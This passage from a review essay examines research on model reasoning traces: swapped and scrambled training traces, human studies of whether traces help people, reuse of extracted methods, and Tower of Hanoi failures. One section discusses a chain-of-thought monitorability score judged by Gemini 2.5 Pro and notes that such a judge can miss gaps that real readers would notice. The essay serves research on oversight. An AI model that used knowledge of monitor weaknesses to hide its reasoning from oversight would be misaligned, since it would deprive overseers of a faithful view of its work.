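A smaller experiment that mixed the two sorts of trace supports this. Accuracy fell when some training traces came from other mazes, but recovered when nearly all did. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. If every trace is irrelevant, a model can learn to ignore their content, but if only some are, it can neither rely on the traces nor safely ignore them.

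This also limits what the swapped models can show about ordinary ones. Their success shows that a model can find paths without a meaningful trace, but a model trained on correct traces may have learned to use them. A more direct test would be to replace that model's trace with one from another maze just before it writes the path, and see whether it still succeeds.

For the ordinary models, the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 88% to 52% on searches longer than any in training, much as in the word problems. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the random-walls model's accuracy on its own type of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the valid share fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model's valid share stayed around 98% on its own mazes, so rewarding only correct paths doesn't always make traces less valid.

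### Swapping and scrambling the word problems

Puduppully and colleagues, who include two of the maze researchers, tried the same swap on their word problems. They also scrambled traces by shuffling all the tokens in the first 10% or more of the sentences, leaving the rest intact.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
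| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces scores 82%, lower than the 88% for the model trained with no trace. Most of the problems in that column are short, and a model can solve nearly all problems with up to four operations without a trace. On problems with 20 or more operations, both models score close to the 15% they would get by always answering 0. Swapped traces therefore brought no benefit at any of these lengths.

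The partly scrambled traces did help. Measured against a baseline with no trace, the model trained on traces with 30% scrambled gained 68% of the benefit of correct traces at 15 operations, 39% at 20 and 25% at 23. None of its traces could pass the check, because each begins with an unreadable block and the check fails a trace with one bad patch just as it fails complete nonsense.

Most of the useful text in these traces was still there. After the scrambled block, the model wrote ordinary steps about the right problem, using values that it should have calculated in the block, so it must have worked them out without a legible derivation. A model can do a few operations without a trace, so it makes sense that scrambling the first 10% did no harm and that scrambling more did increasing harm.

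To explain why swapped traces helped with mazes but not with word problems, Puduppully and colleagues point out that their harder word problems need longer chains of calculation, while the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout of a grid of fixed size. The form of the answer probably matters too. A path is a long list of cells, and the model can use each cell it has written to choose the next. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so the model has to finish the calculation before writing it, and it can't use a trace about another problem to store intermediate results.

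Training also affected how often the traces included unnecessary steps. Earlier research on iGSM had treated the absence of such steps as evidence of planning, but in the standard problems the question is always about the last quantity in the chain. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem and asked about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, asking about the salivary glands would make the last two steps unnecessary. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in larger problems with more distractions it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the original question. This weakens the case for planning, but over 90% of the traces still stopped where they should have, so the model usually adapted to the question.

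Training a model instead on traces that calculated every quantity, needed or not, lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 86.5% on problems with 15 operations but raised it from 58.0% to 68.7% on problems with 23. A second run gave a similar result. The longer training traces may have prepared the model for longer problems. If so, traces with only the necessary calculations aren't always the best to train on.

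### Wrong content and broken order in a larger model

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that could already solve many maths problems, on altered traces. They took 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and changed either the content of the steps or their arrangement. They also trained it on a similar number of traces that ended in wrong answers.

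Training on the correct traces raised average accuracy on four sets of maths problems by 9.6 points, from 56.7% to 66.3%. The last column shows how much of that gain survived each change:

| Change to the training traces | Amount changed | Average accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with wrong final answers | All | 63.1% | 67% |
| Random digits | 50% | 64.2% | 78% |
| Random digits | 70% | 62.0% | 55% |
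| Random digits | 100% | 2.7% | None |
| Steps in random order | 33% | 62.3% | 58% |
| Steps in random order | 67% | 57.2% | 5% |
| Steps in random order | 100% | 56.1% | None |
| Steps from other problems | 33% | 63.7% | 73% |
| Steps from other problems | 67% | 52.0% | None |
| Steps from other problems | 100% | 44.5% | None |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its individual steps hardly does. The comparison at about 70% supports this conclusion, since randomizing digits preserved over half of the gain while randomizing the order of steps preserved almost none. The model trained on fully shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

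But their conclusion is too strong. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower with wrong answers than with correct ones, which is a third of the gain. When they changed a third of the steps, the structural changes lowered accuracy about as much as the wrong answers did. When every digit was random, the model lost nearly all of its ability, including what it had before training.

The frequency of the right digit may explain why performance collapsed between 70% and 100%. If 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, 30% because it was left alone and 7% by chance. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so the right digit is by far the most common and the model can learn it. At 100%, all ten digits are equally common, so the model can't learn which one is right.

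The traces with wrong answers may also have contained a lot of good reasoning, since one mistake near the end can make the answer wrong. Using steps from other problems changes the content as well as the structure, so random order is the cleanest test of structure. Small differences in the table don't mean much, because one of the four sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and each of them moves the average by 0.8 points.

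### From small models to large ones

A small model trained from scratch learns only from its training set, so the effect of changing the traces is easy to identify. A large model has already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining. It may tolerate wrong numbers in a few thousand traces because it can already calculate and mainly learns from the traces when to check its work or try another approach. In that case, its tolerance would be weak evidence about whether it uses the numbers in its own traces.

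Valmeekam and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained further on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A\* traces written as English sentences:

| Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

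Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, noting that training on swapped traces raised the model's score on Wilson mazes far above its original 1.3%. But training on answers alone raised it slightly more. Swapped traces did worse than answers alone on four of the five types of maze, and worse than correct traces on all five. So the claim that corrupted traces generalise better did not hold for Qwen3-8B, the one pretrained model on which they tested it. They suspect that the model had already seen maze problems, which would explain why it needed so little help from a trace.

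The drop in validity on unfamiliar problems did carry over. When the model trained on correct traces found a correct path through any of the loop-free mazes, its trace was always valid. Only 33.7% of its correct paths had a valid trace on the drunkard's walk mazes, and only 6.6% on the random walls. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from their small models to frontier systems. An 8-billion-parameter model is still far from the frontier, but its results make it harder to dismiss the gap between correct answers and valid traces as something that only happens in tiny models.

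## People following a model's reasoning

A person can overlook or correct small errors that would make a checking program reject a reasoning trace. But people skim, get tired and lack background knowledge, so a trace that passes every check may still be useless to them.

Researchers have set people four different tasks with a model's reasoning. For the 7^100 trace, they would look like this:

- Rating: say how clear the reasoning about remainders is, on a scale from 1 to 5.
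- Predicting: read part of the trace and say what the model will write next, or which earlier sentence the next one depends on.
- Solving the same problem: use the trace, without its stated answer, to find the remainder for 7^100.
- Solving a new problem: read the trace, then find the remainder when you divide 3^53 by 7.

Only the last two are replays, because only they test whether the reasoning reproduces the model's success. Ratings and predictions are still worth examining because people often use them as evidence that a trace is understandable.

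### Rating a trace

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the traces that people find easiest to understand with the traces that are best for training models. The questions gave a few facts about a person and asked which of them overlapped in time. There were four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's original traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote from them afterwards, and short traces that a program built from the relevant facts. For each kind, 25 people read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. The figures seem to be averages, although the paper calls them medians:

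| Statement or question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood how the model reasoned | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People liked R1's traces least, but training on them gave the highest accuracy in three of the four small models that Bhambri and colleagues tested. The program's traces, which people liked most, were among the worst for training. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reports the same pattern of ratings.

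Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and should produce explanations for users separately. The results suggest that the two aims can conflict. They don't show that being hard to read makes a trace better for training, because R1's traces are also wordier, and the extra length could give a model more to learn from while giving a person more to read.

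The ratings are also a poor guide to what a trace contains. People thought R1's traces had more gaps than the summaries, although the summariser was instructed to condense each trace into fewer than 100 words and almost certainly left steps out. The raters were probably judging how smoothly the text read, which they could do without checking whether they could get from the facts to the answer.

Pal and colleagues also asked people to rate traces, to see whether they preferred the ones that led different models to the same answer. The participants were 15 computer science or healthcare researchers, and the traces were for ten of the medical calculation problems used in the experiments on models. Each participant saw five examples and rated how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed and how confident they were that they had understood. They also ranked the traces from most to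 least understandable. The traces came from gpt-oss, DAPO and two of the mixtures in which some models proposed sentences and another chose between them.

Ratings tracked consistency between models more closely than accuracy. On clarity, for example, people rated the best mixture 1.58 points above gpt-oss's own traces. Pal and colleagues advise caution because there were only four kinds of trace. The models' average accuracy also ranged only from 38% to 40% across the four, which left little variation for the ratings to track. And gpt-oss had written some or all of the sentences in the two low-rated kinds but none in the two high-rated kinds, so the ratings may show little more than that people disliked its style.

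The significance tests also make the results look more certain than they should. The published tests use 375 pairs of ratings, but fifteen people who each see five examples can give at most 75 pairs for any two kinds of trace, so the tests seem to include the same ratings more than once.

Pal and colleagues say they asked for ratings instead of having people use the traces largely because the problems require medical expertise that many participants lacked. But a lack of expertise can also be an advantage in a replay. If hardly anyone can do the calculation alone but many people can do it with the trace, the method almost certainly came from the trace.

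### A model judging on people's behalf

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores, each from 0 to 4, that come closer to the idea of a replay. Legibility measures whether a person can read and follow the trace. Coverage measures whether a person with the same expertise as the user could reach the model's answer from the trace without further non-trivial reasoning.

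The instructions for scoring include several possible traces for a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4. The model's answer for the long side is 5 in each case:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works through the sum | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same sum without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Gives a complete explanation in German | 0 | 4 |
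| Works through the sum correctly, then wrongly "corrects" the result to 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last example shows how coverage differs from replayability. Someone who followed that trace to the end would answer 2.92, not 5. Emmons and colleagues give it full marks for coverage because they want to know whether a monitor could find the necessary reasoning, and a contradiction elsewhere in the trace doesn't remove that reasoning. For the same reason, a trace in which the model admits guessing on a multiple-choice question also gets full marks, although a person couldn't reproduce the guess by reasoning.

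The scores came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than from people. It read the traces and estimated what a person could do with them. On correct answers to hard questions, five models averaged 97 to 100% of the maximum score for legibility and 95 to 99% for coverage. Scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, gave similar results.

Emmons and colleagues checked the judge by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense lowered the legibility score, and deleting steps lowered the coverage score, so the judge can detect serious damage. But a capable judge may fill in a missing step without noticing. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's abilities implicitly determine which steps a trace can skip.

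Two comparisons suggest that the judge is more generous than real readers. It gave DeepSeek-R1 99% for legibility, but in Bhambri and colleagues' study, the average rating for understanding R1's reasoning was 3.46, about 62% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top, even though the questions were meant to be easy for ordinary people. The judge also gave gpt-oss-120b 97% for coverage, while the same model's traces ranked near the bottom in Roytburg and colleagues' tests with weak readers. These comparisons are rough, because the questions and scales differ and the judge was told not to penalise long-windedness, but they are still a good reason to test the scores against people who have to produce an answer.

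### Predicting what depends on what

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. They took 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school maths problems, and worked out the correct answers as follows:

1. Pick a target sentence in the trace.
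2. Delete one earlier sentence, leave everything else before the target in place, and have the model write the target sentence again. The model always chooses its most likely next token, so chance plays no part.
3. If the new sentence has a clearly different meaning, count the deleted sentence as an influence on the target.

Eighty participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, then answered 50 multiple-choice questions each. Each question showed the trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing.

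Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct only 40% of the time.

The published example shows why the test was so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that filler the model would have moved on to something else ("So first, maybe I should find ..."). The natural choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the model didn't need it because the distance was still in the question.

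A participant could understand the calculation perfectly and still get the question wrong, because the experiment measured what would change the next sentence, not what would change the strategy or the final answer. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" surely wouldn't stop a capable model from multiplying 3 by 3 by 60. Levy and colleagues are right that people shouldn't read a trace as a causal record, but the result doesn't show that people can't use it to solve the problem.

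Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that participants were following a sensible rule that tended to lead them to the wrong option, such as looking for the sentence with the relevant number, rather than just guessing. With only about 25 questions per model, it's hard to say whether the models or the particular questions caused the difference.

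### Answering the question with the model's help

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, came much closer to a replay. People answered a question, read a model's rationale for it (a short explanation, usually of one to three sentences) and answered again. Five people did this for each question, and a majority vote decided the answer. The yes-or-no questions came from StrategyQA, which requires people to combine facts, and the science questions from OpenBookQA. This table gives the results for the largest and smallest of the three models that wrote the rationales:

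| Questions | Model | Wrong before, right after | Wrong after | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| StrategyQA | T5-Large | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-3 | 16.1% | 54.2% | 29.7% |
| OpenBookQA | T5-Large | 14.9% | 59.8% | 25.3% |

Joshi and colleagues call only the rationales in the first column of results useful, and conclude that usefulness is far from satisfactory. This is a little harsh on GPT-3, because people already knew the answer to over half of the StrategyQA questions, where a rationale couldn't count as useful. On the questions they first got wrong, people answered correctly after seeing GPT-3's rationale at least 44% of the time (20.3 out of at most 46.1). On OpenBookQA, the figure is at least 23%.

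But the table can't show whether the rationales helped overall, because its "wrong after" column combines people who stayed wrong with people whom the rationale misled. With T5-Large's rationales on StrategyQA, people changed 15.1% of their answers from wrong to right, and may have changed anywhere from 0% to 44.1% from right to wrong. The study also had no group that answered twice without reading a rationale, so some of the corrections may have come from people simply reconsidering, since changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right.

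The scoring also doesn't count cases where people follow a rationale to the model's wrong answer, and GPT-3 got about 40% of the StrategyQA questions wrong. A bad rationale can also lead to a correct answer. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, and the rationale had the movement beginning in the late 1600s and Capone being born in 1888. The movement dates from the 1920s, but the false date is also before Capone's death, so people correctly answered yes. A person who used that date to answer a question about Isaac Newton would go wrong.

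GPT-3 wrote its rationales after giving its answer, so those, at least, aren't quite traces. The rationales are also all far shorter than the traces of current models. The results are therefore more useful as a guide to running such a study than as an estimate of how much today's traces would help.

### Carrying the reasoning over to a new question

Joshi and colleagues then had people answer a related question, showed them the rationale for the original StrategyQA question, and had them answer the related one again. The related questions rephrased the original, reversed its answer, or required similar reasoning. Rationales that had been useful on the original question tended to improve people's answers to the related ones, while rationales that hadn't been useful often made those answers worse. Rationales written by people helped the most.

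Something in a useful rationale appears to carry over to related questions, but it may be facts more than strategy. In one example, the original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and the rationale gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. The related question is whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. In another example, the original question is about fruits rich in vitamin C, the rationale discusses oranges and tooth enamel, and the related question is whether oranges can be bad for health. In both cases, a person can get the answer from the rationale without learning a method.

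The researchers also tested small language models in place of people, scoring each rationale by whether it helped the models answer related questions. The association between this score and the rationale's usefulness to people was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was stronger than the association between usefulness to people and whether the model that wrote the rationale had answered correctly, which was 0.035, but it is too weak for the score to replace testing with people. Pal and colleagues hope that transfer between models can help predict whether an explanation will work for people. This result is a reason for caution, although larger models might predict usefulness to people better.

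Chess provides a clearer case of people learning a strategy from a machine. Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters through example positions, not verbal reasoning. The study supports the idea that people can pick up a model's strategy, but it did not test whether a written trace could teach it to them.

### Testing people with current models' traces

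A limited search turned up no controlled study in which people solve problems using the traces of current reasoning models. In the closest studies, people check a model's answer instead of finding their own.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with five randomly assigned groups. One group saw only the model's answer, another also saw its trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. Participants worked through eight physics, chemistry and maths problems. For each, they said whether they could solve it themselves, and then whether they thought the model's answer was correct. The design is good for studying trust, but judging an answer is different from producing one. A person may reject an answer because of one silly step, or accept it because the text sounds confident, without being able to solve the problem either way.

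In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people checked a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems and gave feedback on any step they thought was wrong. One group saw ordinary reasoning and the other saw reasoning designed for users. Both groups had reasoning to read, so the comparison can't show how much people gain from seeing reasoning rather than none.

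A direct test could work like this:

1. Choose problems that the model solves but few of the participants can solve alone. Pair each with a new problem that needs the same strategy but has different details.
2. Remove the answer from each trace, and have somebody check that no remaining sentence gives it away.
3. Assign participants at random to the four groups below, with the same total time for everyone.
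4. Have them solve the original problem, take the material away, and have them solve the new one.

| Group | What participants get with the original problem | What a comparison with this group would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | Nothing | That people could have solved the problem anyway |
| Answer only | The model's answer | That people worked backwards from the answer |
| Shuffled trace | The trace's sentences in random order, without the answer | That the key terms and numbers were enough |
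| Full trace | The trace in its original order, without the answer | – |

The answer-only group can copy the answer on the original problem, so its results matter mainly on the new problem. The group is worth including because people look for answers. According to *ReTrace* (2025), participants who read raw traces searched for an answer and then verified it, whereas a visual version of the same material let them follow the whole process. Some explanations also reveal the answer indirectly. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) gives the example of a rationale that says Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers. Someone who sees this next to the options "mexico", "diner" and "kitchen" can pick the right one without reading the question.

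Shuffling whole sentences is probably better than shuffling words, because people would give up on obvious nonsense. But the traces would have to be fairly long, since people could easily put three shuffled sentences back in order.

The new problem should also show whether a participant learned the general method or only copied a detail. In the 7^100 example, the remainders repeat every four powers. When powers of 3 are divided by 7, the remainders are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and repeat every six powers. Since 53 is five more than a multiple of 6, the remainder for 3^53 is 5. A participant who learned the method will find the new cycle and answer 5, while one who only remembered that remainders repeat every four powers will answer 3, because 53 is one more than a multiple of 4.

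Some of the traces should contain an error that leads to a predictable wrong answer, as in the tests on models. This would show whether people follow the text or rely on their own knowledge.

The study would have to be much larger than the one with 15 researchers. Suppose each person solves one problem and the full trace raises success from 30% to 45%. Detecting that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 160 people per group, or 640 across the four groups. Giving each person several problems would reduce the number of people needed. A fifth group that reads only a summary would also be worth adding, because that is all many users of commercial models can see.

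## Applying the reasoning to new problems

A reader that answers 1 to the 7^100 question may have followed the trace's method, copied its answer or already known the answer. Testing more readers on the same question doesn't show which they did, because all three give 1. A new problem usually has a different answer, so a reader that only copied or remembered the old one will fail.

Giving one model's reasoning trace to another doesn't test whether the reasoning works on new problems, because the second model gets the same problem that the first one solved. When Pal and colleagues ask whether explanations "generalize", they mean from one model to another.

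### Three distances from the original problem

How much a new problem can show depends on how much of the old trace still holds. The table gives three new problems for a reader that has seen the 7^100 trace, and the answers that three ways of using the trace would produce:

| What changes | New problem | Copying the old answer | Keeping the old cycle length of 4 | Following the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
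| The numbers | Remainder when 7^102 is divided by 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The intermediate facts | Remainder when 3^53 is divided by 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| The whole problem, but not the idea | 102nd digit after the decimal point in 1/7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

For 7^102, the list of remainders in the trace (2, 4, 3, 1) is still correct. Since 102 is two more than a multiple of 4, the reader takes the second number in the list. The new problem exposes a reader who only copies the trace's answer, but a reader can still succeed by using the list without knowing how the author found it.

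The proposed study with people uses 3^53 as its new problem. The remainders differ from those in the original problem and repeat every six powers, so only the procedure can be reused.

The last problem is to find the 102nd decimal digit of 1/7, with no mention of powers or remainders. The digits repeat as 142857, and 102 is a multiple of 6, so the answer is the sixth digit, 7. Here the reader also has to recognise that the trace's idea applies. If it fails, the experimenter can tell it to use that idea and try again, to distinguish a failure to recognise that the idea applies from a failure to understand it.

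A method that worked on earlier problems can also fail on a changed one. When powers of 2 are divided by 12, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 4, 8 and so on. They settle into a cycle of length 2 that never contains a 1. A reader that has learned "if the exponent is a multiple of the cycle length, the answer is 1" will answer 1 for 2^100, but the correct answer is 4. Problems like this test whether the reader knows why the rule worked, and therefore when it doesn't apply.

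### Reusing methods from earlier traces

Several research teams have extracted methods from models' traces and given them to models working on later problems. The teams mainly aimed to improve performance, so their experiments don't always isolate what carried over.

In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model solve a problem, review its solution, and write reusable steps as short named instructions, which they call behaviours. One behaviour is to count possibilities systematically, without missing any or counting any twice.

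Behaviours from 1,000 MATH training problems were tested on 500 other MATH problems. Each test problem came with all the behaviours for its subject, between 91 and 144. For AIME, 1,457 behaviours came from the 60 problems of 2022 and 2023, and each problem from 2024 and 2025 was supplied with the 40 most relevant. The models given the behaviours were the 70-billion-parameter model itself and Qwen3-32B.

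With the behaviours, the readers wrote up to 46% fewer tokens at similar or better accuracy, so the benefit that transferred was mainly speed. The paper also reports up to 10% higher accuracy, but in that experiment the model reused behaviours on the same question that had produced them, which isn't transfer to a new problem.

Many of the behaviours are standard facts, such as the formula for the area of a circle. They remind a model of something it already knows, so it doesn't have to derive it again. No reader received behaviours from an unrelated subject, so part of the saving could come from readers imitating the terse style of the notes.

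Didolkar and colleagues also trained four models on traces that the 70-billion-parameter model had written with behaviours in its prompt, and compared them with copies trained on its ordinary traces. The first group did better on AIME at nearly every length limit, with no behaviours in the prompt. Correct answers were about equally common in the two training sets (44.4% and 42.7%), so the accuracy of the training data doesn't explain the difference. The length limits, which ranged from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, might explain it, because a model that has learned to write concisely is more likely to finish within the limit.

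#### Strategies for agents

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, applied the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, such as finding an order on a shopping site. After each task, the agent judges whether it succeeded and writes a few general lessons from the attempt. It then retrieves relevant lessons for later tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks:

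| Model | No memory | Records of past attempts | Extracted routines | Extracted lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Records of past attempts, the closest thing here to worked examples, added only about one point, while the lessons added 4.6 to 8.3 points. The lessons drew on failures as well as successes, whereas the other two kinds of memory used only successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% of the shopping tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both. Lessons from failures therefore explain some, but not most, of the advantage.

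The later tasks use the same few websites, which weakens the test. A lesson about where one shop keeps its order history is useful, but it is closer to a remembered fact than to a strategy. Tasks that span several sites are a better test, and Ouyang and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6 points over the strongest alternative on these. Judging by the percentages, however, this set has only 29 tasks, and the three models solved one, two and one more tasks than with that alternative.

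In a separate test on unfamiliar kinds of website, lessons raised the share of individual steps that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of whole tasks it completed rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%. The lessons seem to have carried over something general, but far too little for the model to complete most tasks.

#### Traces from related problems

The comparison closest to a replay comes from Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*. They collected the traces that an older Google model, Gemini-2-thinking, had written for 59,000 problems, mostly in maths. For each new problem, a search program picked the three most relevant traces or excerpts, and the reader saw these along with the problem. A smaller model also rewrote the traces in three shorter forms. These are the scores on the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026:

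| Text supplied | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Random general passages | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Solutions to related problems, without the traces | 81.7% | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole traces | 86.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Excerpts from traces | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Traces rewritten as procedures | 91.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| Traces rewritten as key ideas | 88.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
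| Traces rewritten as likely mistakes | 93.3% | 81.7% | 76.7% |

Excerpts from traces beat finished solutions by 10 points for GPT-5 and 11.7 for Gemini, but by only 1.7 for gpt-oss-120b. The gains were smaller on graduate-level science questions and programming problems, where Gemini did better with finished solutions than with excerpts (56.4% versus 48.0% on the programming problems).

Each AIME problem is worth 1.7 points, so GPT-5's gain from excerpts equals three problems. Arabzadeh and colleagues say that they averaged eight answers per problem, which should have reduced the noise. But every AIME score in their results is a multiple of 1/60, the value of one problem, which would be very unlikely if the scores were averages of eight answers. The scores may well count each problem only as solved or unsolved.

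Gemini's gain of 16 problems is too large to be noise, but much of it may be due to the output limit of about 16,000 tokens. In the paper's main example, Gemini failed all eight unaided attempts at a problem about pairing up whole numbers, and every attempt broke off mid-sentence. With three lists of likely mistakes in its prompt, it solved the problem in seven of eight attempts. The published excerpts from those lists come from problems about infinite sets and give general advice, such as testing a claim on concrete examples. They don't contain the key step, which is to break the set into blocks and multiply the number of possibilities for each. The lists probably helped Gemini finish its own solution rather than teaching it one.

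The results also depended on which model wrote the traces. When gpt-oss-120b wrote traces for the same 59,000 problems, excerpts from them lowered Gemini's AIME score from 53.3% to 45.0% and GPT-5's score on the science questions from 83.8% to 52.0%. Bad strategies alone seem unlikely to lower a strong model's score by 32 points, so the excerpts may also have disrupted the format of GPT-5's answers.

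### Supplying the algorithm

A reader can understand a method perfectly and still make a mistake while carrying it out. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by putting the complete solution algorithm in the prompt. They used two puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
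- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. With *n* of each colour this takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.

The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested solved small puzzles but failed almost completely above a certain size. Giving the models an algorithm for solving the puzzles didn't improve performance, and they still collapsed at about the same size. The researchers find this surprising because following a procedure should take much less work than inventing one. They conclude that the models are poor at following logical steps.

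Tower of Hanoi is a textbook puzzle, so the models very probably knew the algorithm already. Giving it to them therefore can't show whether a model benefits from a strategy that is new to it. The result does suggest that finding the strategy wasn't what held the models back.

A sudden collapse also doesn't require a model to lose the strategy. Suppose that it applies the algorithm correctly but makes each move with a small, constant chance of error, and never notices its mistakes. Its chance of a perfect solution is then the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves:

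| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Under 0.01% | 2% |

This also explains some of the behaviour that Shojaee and colleagues call inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its first error comes at move 100 on average regardless of the number of disks, so it will often come earlier on the larger puzzle by chance.

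#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The models' output limit of 64,000 tokens doesn't directly explain why they began to fail at eight disks. If a move takes about ten tokens, a full list for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit, but a list for eight disks needs only about 2,600. Checker Jumping lists are shorter still, at 120 moves for ten checkers of each colour. Near the point of collapse, the models also started to write shorter traces, with plenty of room left. The limit may still matter indirectly, since a model that stopped because the list was too long would score the same as one that couldn't continue.

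The design of a third puzzle, River Crossing, is a more serious problem. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. For more than three pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people. Six or more pairs can't all cross with that boat, so a score of zero at those sizes isn't evidence about reasoning. This doesn't affect the supplied-algorithm test, which didn't include River Crossing.

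River Crossing may still be the best evidence that the model's strategy was poor. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it, typically going wrong after about four. The same model was almost perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, so a slip in execution is unlikely to explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger examples of River Crossing are rare on the web. Giving the model the algorithm for this puzzle would have been much more informative than giving it the one for Hanoi.

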